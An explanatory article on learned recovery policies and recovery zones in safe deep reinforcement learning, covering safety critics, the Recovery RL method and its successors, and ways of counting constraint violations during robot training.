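# Learned recovery policies and recovery zones in deep reinforcement learning

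## Reinforcement learning under safety constraints, and why a second policy was proposed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor actions that earn more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Outside a simulator, some errors cause damage, and safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit it.

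One technique in that branch gives the agent two learned policies, or rules for choosing actions. The task policy pursues the reward. The recovery policy takes over when a learned estimate of danger is too high, and tries to steer the system back to safety. The recovery zone is the region where the recovery policy takes over, and the composite policy is the combination of the two policies that the agent runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, groups recovery policies with shields and action masks, which replace or block an unsafe action before the agent takes it.

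### The basic vocabulary, on a point robot

The example here is a test case from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), in which a point robot, a dot that moves on a flat surface, must reach a goal point while avoiding obstacles. The dot starts about 50 units from the goal and succeeds when it comes within one unit of it.

The state is the agent's description of its situation, here the dot's position. An action is a push in some direction. The dot moves to a new state, with some drag and a little random jitter, and the agent receives a reward equal to minus the remaining distance to the goal, so the reward is higher when the dot is closer. A transition is the record of one step (state, action, reward, next state), and an episode is a run of steps from the start until success, failure or a time limit. This set-up is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that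 the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The agent seeks a policy that maximises the return over the whole episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. A Q-function gives the expected return after taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy, which lets the agent compare actions. The Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the next step. The agent can therefore learn from single transitions, moving its estimate towards that sum each time, without waiting for the episode to end.

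A table could hold all these values for a grid of a few hundred squares. But the dot's position varies continuously, and a camera image has thousands of pixels, so deep reinforcement learning approximates the table with a neural network. The network estimates values for states the agent has never visited from those it has, which makes the method practical but also means the estimates can be badly wrong where data are sparse. Many algorithms train one network as the policy and another, called the critic, as the Q-function.

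Several distinctions between reinforcement learning algorithms matter for recovery policies. An on-policy method updates the policy only from transitions that the current policy has just produced, while an off-policy method can also learn from data produced by an older version of the policy, another controller or a human operator. Thananjeyan's group gave their agent examples of collisions by placing the dot at random positions and driving it into the nearest obstacle. A crude scripted controller produced those recordings, so learning from them requires an off-policy method. Online learning happens while the agent interacts with its surroundings, and offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded transitions. Model-based methods learn to predict the next state and plan with those predictions, while model-free methods learn values or actions directly.

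### Adding the walls

The set-up so far does not forbid touching an obstacle. A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost function and a limit on cost. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form, in which the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a bound C. The paper distinguishes budget tasks, in which the agent may incur some cost, from binary tasks, in which any cost makes the episode unsafe.

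Work on recovery policies mostly uses a binary signal, with c = 1 in states the designer has marked as unsafe and c = 0 everywhere else. Thananjeyan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), defines an unsafe state, also called a "constraint violation", as one that indicates undesirable behaviour according to the user, such as a broken object or an arm inside a forbidden part of the workspace. A binary label is easier to provide than a graded cost, but the agent receives it only after the harm has happened, so the agent also needs some way to anticipate unsafe states.

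*Recovery RL* defines Q_risk as the expected discounted sum of future violation signals, Q_risk = E[c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + …]. The problem is then to find the policy with the highest expected return whose Q_risk at the start is no greater than a risk threshold ε. The risk discount γ_risk is separate from the reward discount. For one of the point-robot tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then counts as 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is over the threshold, while a certain collision six steps away counts as about 0.26, which is under it. A network that estimates Q_risk is called a safety critic.

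Many studies end the episode when a violation occurs, partly for realism. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, it can do nothing useful until a person wipes up the milk. Ending the episode also means that at most one violation can occur per episode, so with γ_risk = 1 the expected sum is exactly the probability that the agent ever hits a wall. Without termination, a dot that scraped along a wall for ten steps would have a sum of 10, so the expected sum could exceed 1 and would not be a probability.

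Ending episodes early can also make learning more efficient. Sun and colleagues modified a constrained problem so that the agent moves to a permanent end state, with a fixed final reward, as soon as its accumulated cost passes the limit. They proved that if the final reward is low enough, the best policy for the modified problem is also the best policy for the constrained one. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, they also showed that this change improves the bound on worst-case reward lost during learning by a factor of at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the total number of states and |S_c| is the number of forbidden ones. If half the states in a large problem are forbidden, the bound improves by a factor of at least about two.

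The drawback is that an agent that stops at every wall rarely explores far from its starting point, a problem that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. To address it, they added a learned context variable that helps the policy generalise across states, rather than applying a standard algorithm directly.

### Safe at the end, or safe all the way through

A policy that never hits a wall once trained may have hit walls ten thousand times during training. These collisions don't matter in simulation, but on hardware each one has consequences. Researchers who work on recovery policies count them as training-time violations, separately from the behaviour of the finished policy.

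In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that the field would have to address the harm agents can do while learning. They expected training to move from simulators into the real world because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate, and they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for the problem. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release page for their test suite, illustrates the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

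Methods designed to satisfy constraints can still violate them during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several methods on two Safety Gym tasks, including Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits each policy update so that the estimated cost stays within bounds, and a Lagrangian method of the kind described below. Both violated the constraint repeatedly, most of all early in training. This is to be expected, since a network that has seen few collisions has little basis for predicting them. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) state in *Leave no Trace* that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Using prior data can move those visits to a safer setting, such as a simulator or a supervised session, but the data must still include failures.

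### One policy with two jobs

Suppose the shortest path to the goal runs through a narrow gap. The agent has to try the gap to learn whether it is worth using, but the random actions it explores with also send it into the walls. A single policy that must both explore and stay safe therefore has conflicting objectives in the places where exploration is most informative.

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward on each violation. If λ is too small, the agent still takes risky routes and accepts the collisions. If it is too large, the agent becomes too cautious to explore well. Thananjeyan and colleagues included this method in their comparisons and noted its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". But the best value of λ ranged from 20 to 3,000 across their six simulated tasks, and finding it took heavy tuning, which means more training runs and more collisions.

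A Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets the weight on risk automatically. The algorithm minimises the usual training loss plus λ(Q_risk − ε), where Q_risk is the estimated risk and ε is the threshold. It raises λ while the estimated risk exceeds the threshold and lowers λ when the risk falls below it. The method is general and easy to add to existing algorithms. However, λ rises only after the policy has become too risky, and Thananjeyan and colleagues found that its starting value strongly affected the results.

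One can refuse to execute dangerous actions instead of discouraging them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained a safety critic in a setting where failure was tolerable, then moved the agent to a harder task. At each step, the method draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and picks among the rest. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, it takes the least risky one. A Lagrange term in the training loss pushes the policy towards actions below the threshold.

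The researchers ran all their experiments in simulation. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4 fell about 5% of the time during learning, while the same algorithm without the safety critic fell about three times as often. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a cube, their method dropped the cube least often of the methods compared, but the unconstrained algorithm ended up better at the task. The researchers called their safety policy overly cautious there. They also proved that every policy produced during learning on the new task stays within the risk threshold, under assumptions that include an exact safety critic and practice data covering everything the agent later encounters. They said their experiments did not rely on those assumptions.

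### Where the second policy came from

Switching to a safety controller when danger approaches is an old idea in control engineering. With equations for how a system moves, engineers can compute a set of states from which it can always be kept safe. An ordinary controller runs inside that set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. Thananjeyan names this work, which uses a technique called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, as an inspiration for his own. The technique requires the equations or a good approximation to them, which are hard to get for a gripper pushing blocks or a robot that sees only images.

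Learned components entered safety methods gradually. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, paired a safety function, which rates how safe a state is, with a backup policy that leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, first solved for the best policy for returning to the start, then for the best exploration policy that always preserves the ability to return. Their approach suited small environments with a finite number of states. Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy, in 2017 work on visual navigation, trained a neural network to predict collisions but kept a hand-designed controller for emergencies.

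*Leave no Trace* made the backup a deep policy, learned alongside the task. Eysenbach's group trained a forward policy on the task reward and a reset policy on a reward that is high in states resembling the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a minimum, the algorithm blocks the action and the reset policy takes control. In the simplest case, the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, so the Q-value is the probability of getting back and the rule blocks any action that the agent probably cannot undo. A person, or the simulator in these experiments, resets the system only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. Both policies learn from the same pool of transitions, which is possible because the underlying algorithm is off-policy.

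On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though somewhat more slowly. On a task with a robot running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, because the agent no longer wasted training time stranded at the bottom. The safety check relied on an ensemble of Q-functions trained from different random starting points. With a single network instead, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. Eysenbach and colleagues had no results on real robots, and they listed as a weakness that their method treats all failures as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

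For the point robot, a bigger drawback is how the reset criterion defines safety. A robot deep in a long maze is not in danger just because the way back is hard, but the criterion would keep it near the start until the reset policy had learned to return. Some useful tasks, such as cutting a plank, cannot be undone at all. Srinivasan and colleagues, including Eysenbach, responded by predicting failure directly, and argued that filtering out unsafe actions made the reset policy unnecessary.

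*Recovery RL* kept the direct prediction of risk and brought back the second policy. Krishnan Srinivasan and Chelsea Finn worked on both 2020 papers, and Julian Ibarz worked on both *Leave no Trace* and *Recovery RL*. In *Recovery RL*, a safety critic scores the risk of each action that the task policy proposes. When the score exceeds ε, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce estimated risk, chooses the action for that time step. The recovery policy doesn't have to return to the start. It only has to reach a nearby state where the task policy's proposals are acceptable again, at which point the task policy resumes control.

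The advantage of a separate recovery policy over filtering is clearest when the dot is close to a wall and moving towards it. If the goal lies beyond the wall, all the actions proposed by a reward-seeking policy may point roughly at the wall, and choosing the least risky of them is unlikely to turn the dot around. A policy trained only to lower risk is more likely to produce the right action. The task policy then needs no safety term, so any standard algorithm can train it. Thananjeyan and colleagues added that training jointly for the task and safety can make the task policy worse, because the safety term distorts the optimisation.

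Hand-designed backups remained in use. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a different paper from the 2023 one with the same main title, introduced the Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield. The shield guarantees safety with several backup controllers, then trains one more by reinforcement learning to enlarge the region in which the guarantee holds.

Theory published since 2020 gives some support for separating the task policy from the recovery policy. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually match the task performance of one trained directly under hard constraints. For the approximate filters used in practice, the paper claims only that they can sharply reduce violations without hurting performance if they are permissive enough. A learned recovery zone is not guaranteed to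 be that permissive. Separate policies remove the conflict between reward and safety within one training objective, but somebody still has to decide how early the recovery policy steps in. Experiments in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) again showed that more pessimism makes constraint satisfaction more robust but leaves less room to explore. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested an agent in a small world with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava. It took the long way round with a safety threshold of 0.05 and walked straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2.

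## How a recovery zone and a recovery policy are learned

Before the robot attempts its task, Recovery RL trains its safety critic and recovery policy on recordings that contain violations. Once the robot starts practising, the algorithm keeps updating both, along with the task policy, as new experience comes in.

### Training the safety critic

Q_risk adds up discounted violation signals over the whole future, but a recorded transition covers only one step. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train the critic with an equation that links the risk at one step to the risk at the next, as Srinivasan and colleagues had done:

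Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is the violation signal for the state sₜ, and E is the average over the possible next states and the actions the policy may choose there. In a violating state the factor (1 − cₜ) is zero, so the risk is 1. In every other state the risk is γ_risk times the average risk at the next step.

The equation for an ordinary Q-function has no factor like (1 − cₜ). The factor appears here because the episode ends at a violation, leaving no later costs to add. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods on simulated driving, lets episodes continue after a violation but keeps the factor because it caps the critic's value, which prevents overestimation.

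The critic's network starts out with arbitrary estimates. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's own estimate for the next step. The result is the target, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the target:

loss = ½ × (Q̂_risk(sₜ, aₜ) − target)²

The hat on Q̂_risk marks it as the network's estimate rather than the true value. Suppose γ_risk is 0.65 and the network estimates a risk of 0.40 for some push and 0.90 for the next step. The target is 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585, and the loss is ½ × 0.185², or about 0.017. Training raises the estimate from 0.40 towards 0.585.

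This process starts from the violating states, whose target is 1 whatever the network currently outputs. Once the estimate at a collision is close to 1, the step before it has a target close to 0.65, and the step before that a target close to 0.42. A recorded collision therefore raises the estimates for the steps that led up to it, reaching further back with each round of training.

A network that learns from its own estimates can become unstable, because every update also changes the targets. Thananjeyan and colleagues compute the targets from a separate copy of the network that slowly follows the original, moving 0.5% of the way towards it at each update in most of their tasks. They also pass the network's output, which is a probability, through a sigmoid function to keep it between 0 and 1.

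The algorithm trains two risk critics and uses the larger of their estimates. The recovery policy learns to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk, so underestimates do more harm than overestimates. If a critic underestimates the risk of a particular push into a wall, the recovery policy will tend to settle on that push. Two separately trained critics are less likely to make the same mistake about the same action, and when the larger estimate is used, a dangerous action looks safe only if both critics underestimate its risk. This also enlarges the recovery zone slightly wherever the two critics disagree. For the task policy's critics, the algorithm uses the smaller estimate, because there the harmful error is to expect too much reward.

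### The zone and the switching rule

The recovery zone consists of all pairs of a state and an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold:

recovery zone = {(s, a) : Q_risk(s, a) > ε}

The robot executes the task policy's proposed action a_task if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and the recovery policy's action a_rec otherwise.

The critic scores only the action that the task policy proposes. If the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes the recovery policy's action without a further check, even if that action is risky. A takeover has no fixed length. The task policy proposes a new action at the next step and regains control if that action scores at or below ε.

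The zone contains pairs of states and actions, so a dot right beside a wall is inside it if the dot is about to push towards the wall, and outside it if the dot is about to push away. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered a simpler critic that would score states alone, but it could start a recovery only once the robot had reached an unsafe state. A critic that scores actions can stop a bad push before the robot makes it. In their plots of the trained critic, the estimated risk just above an obstacle is higher for a downward push than for an upward one.

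### How deep the zone is

If a violation is certain to happen in k steps, the equation multiplies 1 by γ_risk once per step, so the correct value is γ_risk^k. The zone starts at the largest k for which that value is above ε.

Navigation 2, one of the point-robot tasks, uses γ_risk = 0.65 and ε = 0.2. The correct value is 0.65 one step before a collision that is certain to happen, 0.42 two steps before, 0.27 three steps before and 0.18 four steps before. Only the last is below 0.2, so the recovery policy takes control three steps before the collision, compared with five steps in the earlier example from Navigation 1.

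The zone is smaller when a violation is uncertain, because the critic's correct value is then the violation's probability times the discount. In Navigation 2, if a collision has probability one half, the correct value is 0.33 one step ahead, 0.21 two steps ahead and 0.14 three steps ahead, so the zone starts only two steps before the possible collision.

The same arithmetic works for the other tasks for which Thananjeyan and colleagues published settings. Object Extraction is a simulated task in which a gripper must lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The last row of the table is for a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which used camera images to steer its tip past obstacles. The settings are for a directly trained recovery policy.

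| Task | γ_risk | ε | Steps before a certain violation | Steps before a violation with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 3 |

The threshold alone says little about how early the recovery policy steps in. The surgical robot had a threshold six times lower than Navigation 1, but for a certain violation its zone is just as deep, because its risk discount falls off much faster. (It is only barely that deep: 0.55⁵ is 0.0503, so a tiny error in the network could move the boundary by a step.)

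The robot can accept a chance of collision higher than ε, because the discount applies even to the next step. In Navigation 2, an action with a 30% chance of causing a collision on the next step, and no danger after that, scores 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, which is within ε, so the robot takes it. On the surgical robot, the same calculation allows actions with up to about a 9% chance.

Raising γ_risk makes the critic's estimates rise more gradually as the robot nears an obstacle, which gives earlier warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high estimates through so much of the space that the critic no longer separated safe situations from unsafe ones. They tuned γ_risk and ε for each task. Because tuning requires trial runs that produce violations, Srinivasan and colleagues considered it unsafe on the target task and tuned both parameters in the practice environment,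 where failures were tolerable.

### What the recordings must contain

The offline data should include many kinds of violations. If the dot has only hit a wall from the north, the critic has little basis for estimating the risk of approaching it from the south. Unlike the expert demonstrations that a robot copies in imitation learning, the recordings do not need to show the robot succeeding at its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that data from other tasks in the same environment would also work, since the walls are in the same place whatever the robot is trying to reach.

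They produced the violations on purpose. For the navigation tasks, they used the scripted drives into the nearest obstacle described earlier. For the block tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the red block, and they added random noise to the gripper's movements once it was close enough that a block was likely to topple. A block counted as toppled if it tilted by at least 15 degrees. They also drove the surgical robot's tip at the nearest obstacle, starting equally often from the left and right sides of the workspace to reduce extrapolation error, the error that a critic makes on actions its data does not cover. A small neural network detected collisions from the robot's own sensor readings.

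The datasets were small for deep learning. Navigation 2 had 8,000 transitions, 778 of them in violating states, and the surgical robot had 6,000, 649 of them violating. Object Extraction had 20,000 transitions, but only 363 were violating, under 2%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, used two million transitions from simulated robots that had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. Half came from the training history of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and half from random actions, which they added because the trained agent's failures tended to look alike. They then kept only the 100 transitions before each violation, as the rest had little to do with safety.

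In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) wanted recorded failures that resembled the ones their robot arm would cause later. In simulation, they added noise to a task policy they had already trained offline and kept the episodes that failed. On the real robot, a person steered the arm by remote control into failures it was likely to run into on its own. Each type of recording took 10 to 20 minutes to collect per task. These recordings probably cover the relevant failures well at first, but as the task policy improves, it may start to fail in ways they don't include.

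### From pretraining to practice

Pretraining the critic and the recovery policy takes 10,000 rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of recorded transitions, updates the critic, and then adjusts the recovery policy to lower the critic's estimate for the action the policy would choose. The method resembles DDPG, an earlier algorithm that improves a policy by following the slope of its critic. The task policy uses Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards some randomness so that the agent explores. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not want the recovery policy to explore widely, so theirs always gives the same action in the same state. They also tested a version that plans its recovery with a learned model of how the robot moves.

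Their recovery policy learns only from the critic's estimate for its next action. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains the critic until its estimates settle, and only then trains the recovery policy. This recovery policy learns by acting in the environment, and its reward at each step is the negative of the critic's risk estimate. Each step in a dangerous state lowers its total reward, so it learns to get out quickly.

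The task policy is usually untrained when the robot starts practising, though in the block tasks it started with 1,000 recorded transitions of the gripper lifting the red block. After each step the algorithm stores the result twice. One copy holds the action that the robot executed and whether it caused a violation. The critic and the recovery policy train on these copies combined with the offline recordings, so the original collisions remain in the training data even if new ones become rare. The other copy, used to train the task policy, holds the reward and the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy overrode it. The algorithm then updates the critic and the recovery policy on a batch of 1,000 stored transitions, and trains the task policy as well.

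Thananjeyan and colleagues describe this process in the maze on their project page. The task policy receives a higher reward the closer the agent is to the goal in a straight line. At first it has no information about the walls, so it heads straight for them, the recovery policy turns it back, and the agent bounces back and forth. Later the task policy reaches the goal but still needs an occasional intervention. By the end of training it has learned the layout, and the recovery policy rarely takes over.

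### What later systems do differently

To estimate the risk of an action, the critic must assume which policy will supply the next action, aₜ₊₁ in the equation. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues use the composite policy, on the grounds that the task policy never runs on its own. Zhang and colleagues instead say that Recovery RL's critic rates the safety of the task policy. This contradicts the Recovery RL paper, but their objection partly applies during pretraining. The task policy is untrained at that stage, and the composite policy takes its actions wherever the estimated risk is low, so the estimated risk can be too high.

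Zhang's group compare this to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous, and never practises on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the learner could keep practising. In their version, the recovery policy supplies the next action, so the critic estimates the risk of taking an action now and then recovering as well as possible.

The choice can change the zone considerably. Suppose a push would leave the dot two steps from a wall in Navigation 2. If the critic assumes that the dot will carry on into the wall, the value is 0.27 and the recovery policy takes over. If it assumes a recovery policy that can reliably turn the dot around in time, the correct value is 0 and the push goes ahead. At the same threshold, assuming the best possible recovery policy never makes the zone larger. A smaller zone gives the task policy more room to explore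 but leaves less margin if the real recovery policy is worse than the critic's estimates imply. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a small threshold to allow for randomness and gaps in the data.

Srinivasan and colleagues, who had no recovery policy, had faced a similar problem. If a critic learns from everything the agent did during practice, including the risky early episodes, it can rate a cautious action as dangerous because of what the agent did next. They therefore trained the critic on recent episodes in which the agent avoided actions that the critic rated too risky. During practice the agent also chose actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, to collect the most data near it.

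Li and colleagues replaced the critic with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Before each action, the model simulates the current task policy for a fixed number of steps and adds up the discounted violations it predicts. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy takes over. This estimate assumes that the task policy will choose the future actions, an assumption that Zhang's group criticised. The criticism has less force here, since Li's task policy had already trained on demonstrations. The estimate also changes as soon as the task policy does, without retraining the model. However, it ignores any danger beyond the last predicted step. Li and colleagues argue that a short lookahead is enough for the pushing and kicking tasks they studied.

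Systems also differ in whether the critic and the recovery policy keep learning once the robot starts its task. To the task policy, an overridden action is one with an unexpected result, so each update to the critic or the recovery policy changes the effects of the task policy's actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that these effects can change even within an episode, which makes the task policy's learning hard to analyse. Zhang and colleagues keep both networks fixed during practice for this reason. Li and colleagues also fix theirs, but because the robot sees too few failures during practice to learn much from them. They report that fixing the networks made exploration on the real robot safer. Srinivasan and colleagues' published procedure for learning the target task also has no critic update. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery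 Policy* (2024) goes furthest, learning both a recovery policy and a goal-reaching policy from recorded data.

If the critic is frozen and the robot collides somewhere the critic rated as safe, nothing prevents the same collision from happening again. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep updating the critic online so that it learns from such collisions, although in their tests removing these updates hurt performance much less than removing the pretraining.

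One answer is to intervene wherever the critic has too little data to be trusted. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic with the same recursive equation, but its network also outputs epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The recovery policy takes over if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty reaches its own threshold, and *SEVI* sets both thresholds using recordings held out from training. The robot can therefore switch to the recovery policy in an unfamiliar situation even if the estimated risk is low. But the recovery policy may have no more relevant data for that situation than the critic.

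The remaining difference is how the recovery policy learns to escape. In Recovery RL, it learns from recordings made mostly by driving the dot at obstacles. Near a wall, those recordings mainly show pushes towards the wall, so the critic has to extrapolate the risk of pushing away, and the recovery policy depends on that extrapolation. Thananjeyan and colleagues listed better pretraining of the recovery policy as future work.

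Li's group and Shithil and Liu both train the recovery policy on examples of successful escapes. Li's group used a scripted controller to record 120 examples per simulated task, starting from situations close to failure. The recovery policy first imitates these recordings and then improves on them with offline reinforcement learning. Shithil and Liu had a person steer the arm back from near-failures by remote control. They argue that a real robot should not learn to recover by trial and error, because the errors would happen where damage is most likely. Their training method rewards low estimated risk while keeping the policy close to the demonstrated movements, so the demonstrations limit how versatile the policy can be.

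Zhang and colleagues are less strict. They train the critic without using its estimates for actions missing from the data, but they let the recovery policy choose such actions. They reason that in a state where every recorded action ended badly, an untried action is better than one that is sure to fail.

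## How violations during training are counted

The systems described so far differ in how early the recovery policy takes over and in which recordings it learned from. Researchers compare them by counting the violations that happen while the task policy learns. They count in several ways, and the same training run can look safe by one measure and unsafe by another.

The simplest measure is the cumulative count, the total number of violations during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot it episode by episode beside a running total of successes. Totals are comparable only between runs of equal length, so other researchers divide by the length of the run. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. An agent that spends 2,000 of its first million steps touching hazards has a cost rate of 0.002. *Benchmarking Safety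 Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate measures for training and testing.

A cost rate doesn't measure how unsafe steps are spread out over time. Suppose two agents train for the same number of steps, and each spends 1,000 of them on a hot surface. One touches the edge for a single step 1,000 times, while the other walks on ten times and stays for 100 steps each time. Their cost rates are the same, but the second agent is more likely to burn. Recording the length of each unbroken stretch of unsafe steps would distinguish the two.

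### What ends an episode

A dot that scrapes along a wall adds one violation to the count if the episode ends there, as in Recovery RL, but can add one for every step if the episode continues, as in SafeRL-Kit. Ending episodes at violations also changes how many chances the agent has to fail. If researchers fix the number of episodes, the count can't exceed that number, and an agent that crashes early in each episode gets little practice. If they fix the number of steps, every crash starts a new episode in which the agent can crash again. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots for a fixed number of steps, using recovery policies trained beforehand, and compared this method with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, running without a recovery policy. The four-legged Ant robot practised for 8 million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps,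 so a robot that never fell would have completed 8,000 episodes. With PPO alone, Ant fell 37,600 times on average, about once every 213 steps.

The count also depends on which states the designer treats as violations. The standard version of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, never ends an episode early, so it counts no state as a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues added a rule that ends the episode when the torso pitches by more than about 90 degrees or moves too far up or down. For Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, they set the limit at 60 degrees of roll or pitch.

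A low violation count can mean that the robot does very little. In some HalfCheetah tests, training collapsed and the robot barely moved, so it rarely fell. Those runs were therefore judged by reward instead.

### Falls until the robot succeeds

One way to avoid crediting an idle robot is to count only the falls that come before it performs well, a measure Daneshmand and colleagues call falls-to-success. They average the reward over a sliding window of about 5% of the logged training record and find the first point where that average crosses a threshold and then stays above it for a whole window. Falls-to-success is the number of falls up to that point. Without the requirement to stay above the threshold, PPO on Go1 would have been counted as successful in all ten runs instead of five.

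Some runs never reach the performance threshold. Daneshmand and colleagues treat these runs as censored, meaning that the number of falls before reaching the threshold is unknown but at least as large as the number so far. Scoring these runs by their total falls would give the best score to a robot that stood still throughout. The paper reports the number of successful runs alongside the average number of falls in those runs, because a method that succeeds only in its three luckiest runs can have a very low average.

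The choice of success threshold can change how methods rank. For HalfCheetah, the paper used a score of 4,800, which conventionally counts as solving the standard version, although the paper's version is harder because episodes can end early. The paper's method reached 4,800 in three of ten runs, and one competing method did so in five. The paper also reported results for seven thresholds per robot. At the lowest HalfCheetah threshold, 2,400, a Lagrangian method succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall, while the paper's method succeeded in nine after about eight. At thresholds of 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than the paper's.

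Falls-to-success counts only the falls before a policy reaches the success threshold. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the threshold after 24 falls but averaged 866 over the whole run. Part of that difference comes from the averaging, since only the first figure excludes the most extreme runs. Even so, someone who plans to keep training the robot after it can walk needs the whole-run average.

### The ratio of successes to violations

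Thananjeyan and colleagues combine the two running totals in a single number:

ratio = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Adding 1 to each total avoids division by zero. It also has a large effect when violations are rare, as these invented results show.

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 401 |
| 400 | 1 | 200.5 |
| 400 | 9 | 40.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 41 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

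The first violation halves the ratio, which is why the published curves have a sawtooth shape. A robot that succeeds 40 times without a violation scores slightly higher than one that succeeds 400 times with nine violations. Whether that ranking is right depends on how harmful a violation is, which the formula doesn't include. A robot with no successes and no violations scores the same as one with 99 of each.

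The ratio also depends on how long the run is. If one robot succeeds in every episode and another succeeds in nine out of ten and violates in the tenth, their ratios after 100 episodes are 101 and about 8.3, so the first scores 12 times higher. After 1,000 episodes, the ratios are 1,001 and about 8.9, and the first scores 112 times higher, although neither robot has changed its behaviour. Thananjeyan and colleagues report gains of 2 to 20 times over earlier methods in simulation. These gains are multiples of this ratio, so they are specific to the number of episodes in each experiment.

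Averaging over runs adds another distortion. If a method achieves 400 successes in each of ten runs, with nine violations in each of the first nine runs and none in the tenth, the mean ratio is 76, although the ratio in a typical run is 40. The raw totals avoid all these problems, and Thananjeyan and colleagues also publish them, mostly in their supplementary material.

That material also includes reward curves, but they leave out every episode that ended in a violation. The stated reason is to avoid a bias against methods that violate often. On the navigation tasks, including those episodes would probably favor such methods instead. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, so a dot that starts 50 units away, moves one unit per step and crashes after five steps scores about −240, while one that reaches the goal in 50 steps scores about −1,275. Leaving out the crashes avoids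 rewarding them, but the curve for a method that crashes in nine episodes out of ten then reflects only the tenth. For the surgical robot, some curves use only one of the three runs.

### How often the recovery policy acts

The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the recovery policy's action replaces the task policy's. This rate is ambiguous because a high value can come from either a task policy that often proposes unsafe actions or an oversized recovery zone. A falling rate can mean that the task policy has learned to avoid danger or that the critic has begun to underestimate risk.

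Counting takeovers can rank robots differently from counting the steps that the recovery policy controls. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, the recovery policy controlled Ant for 27.6% of training steps and HalfCheetah for 7.8%. Takeovers lasted 159 steps on average on Ant and about five on HalfCheetah. But in one logged run for each robot, the recovery policy took over 16,366 times on Ant and 80,546 times on HalfCheetah. It failed to prevent a fall in about 9% of takeovers on Ant and 0.2% on HalfCheetah.

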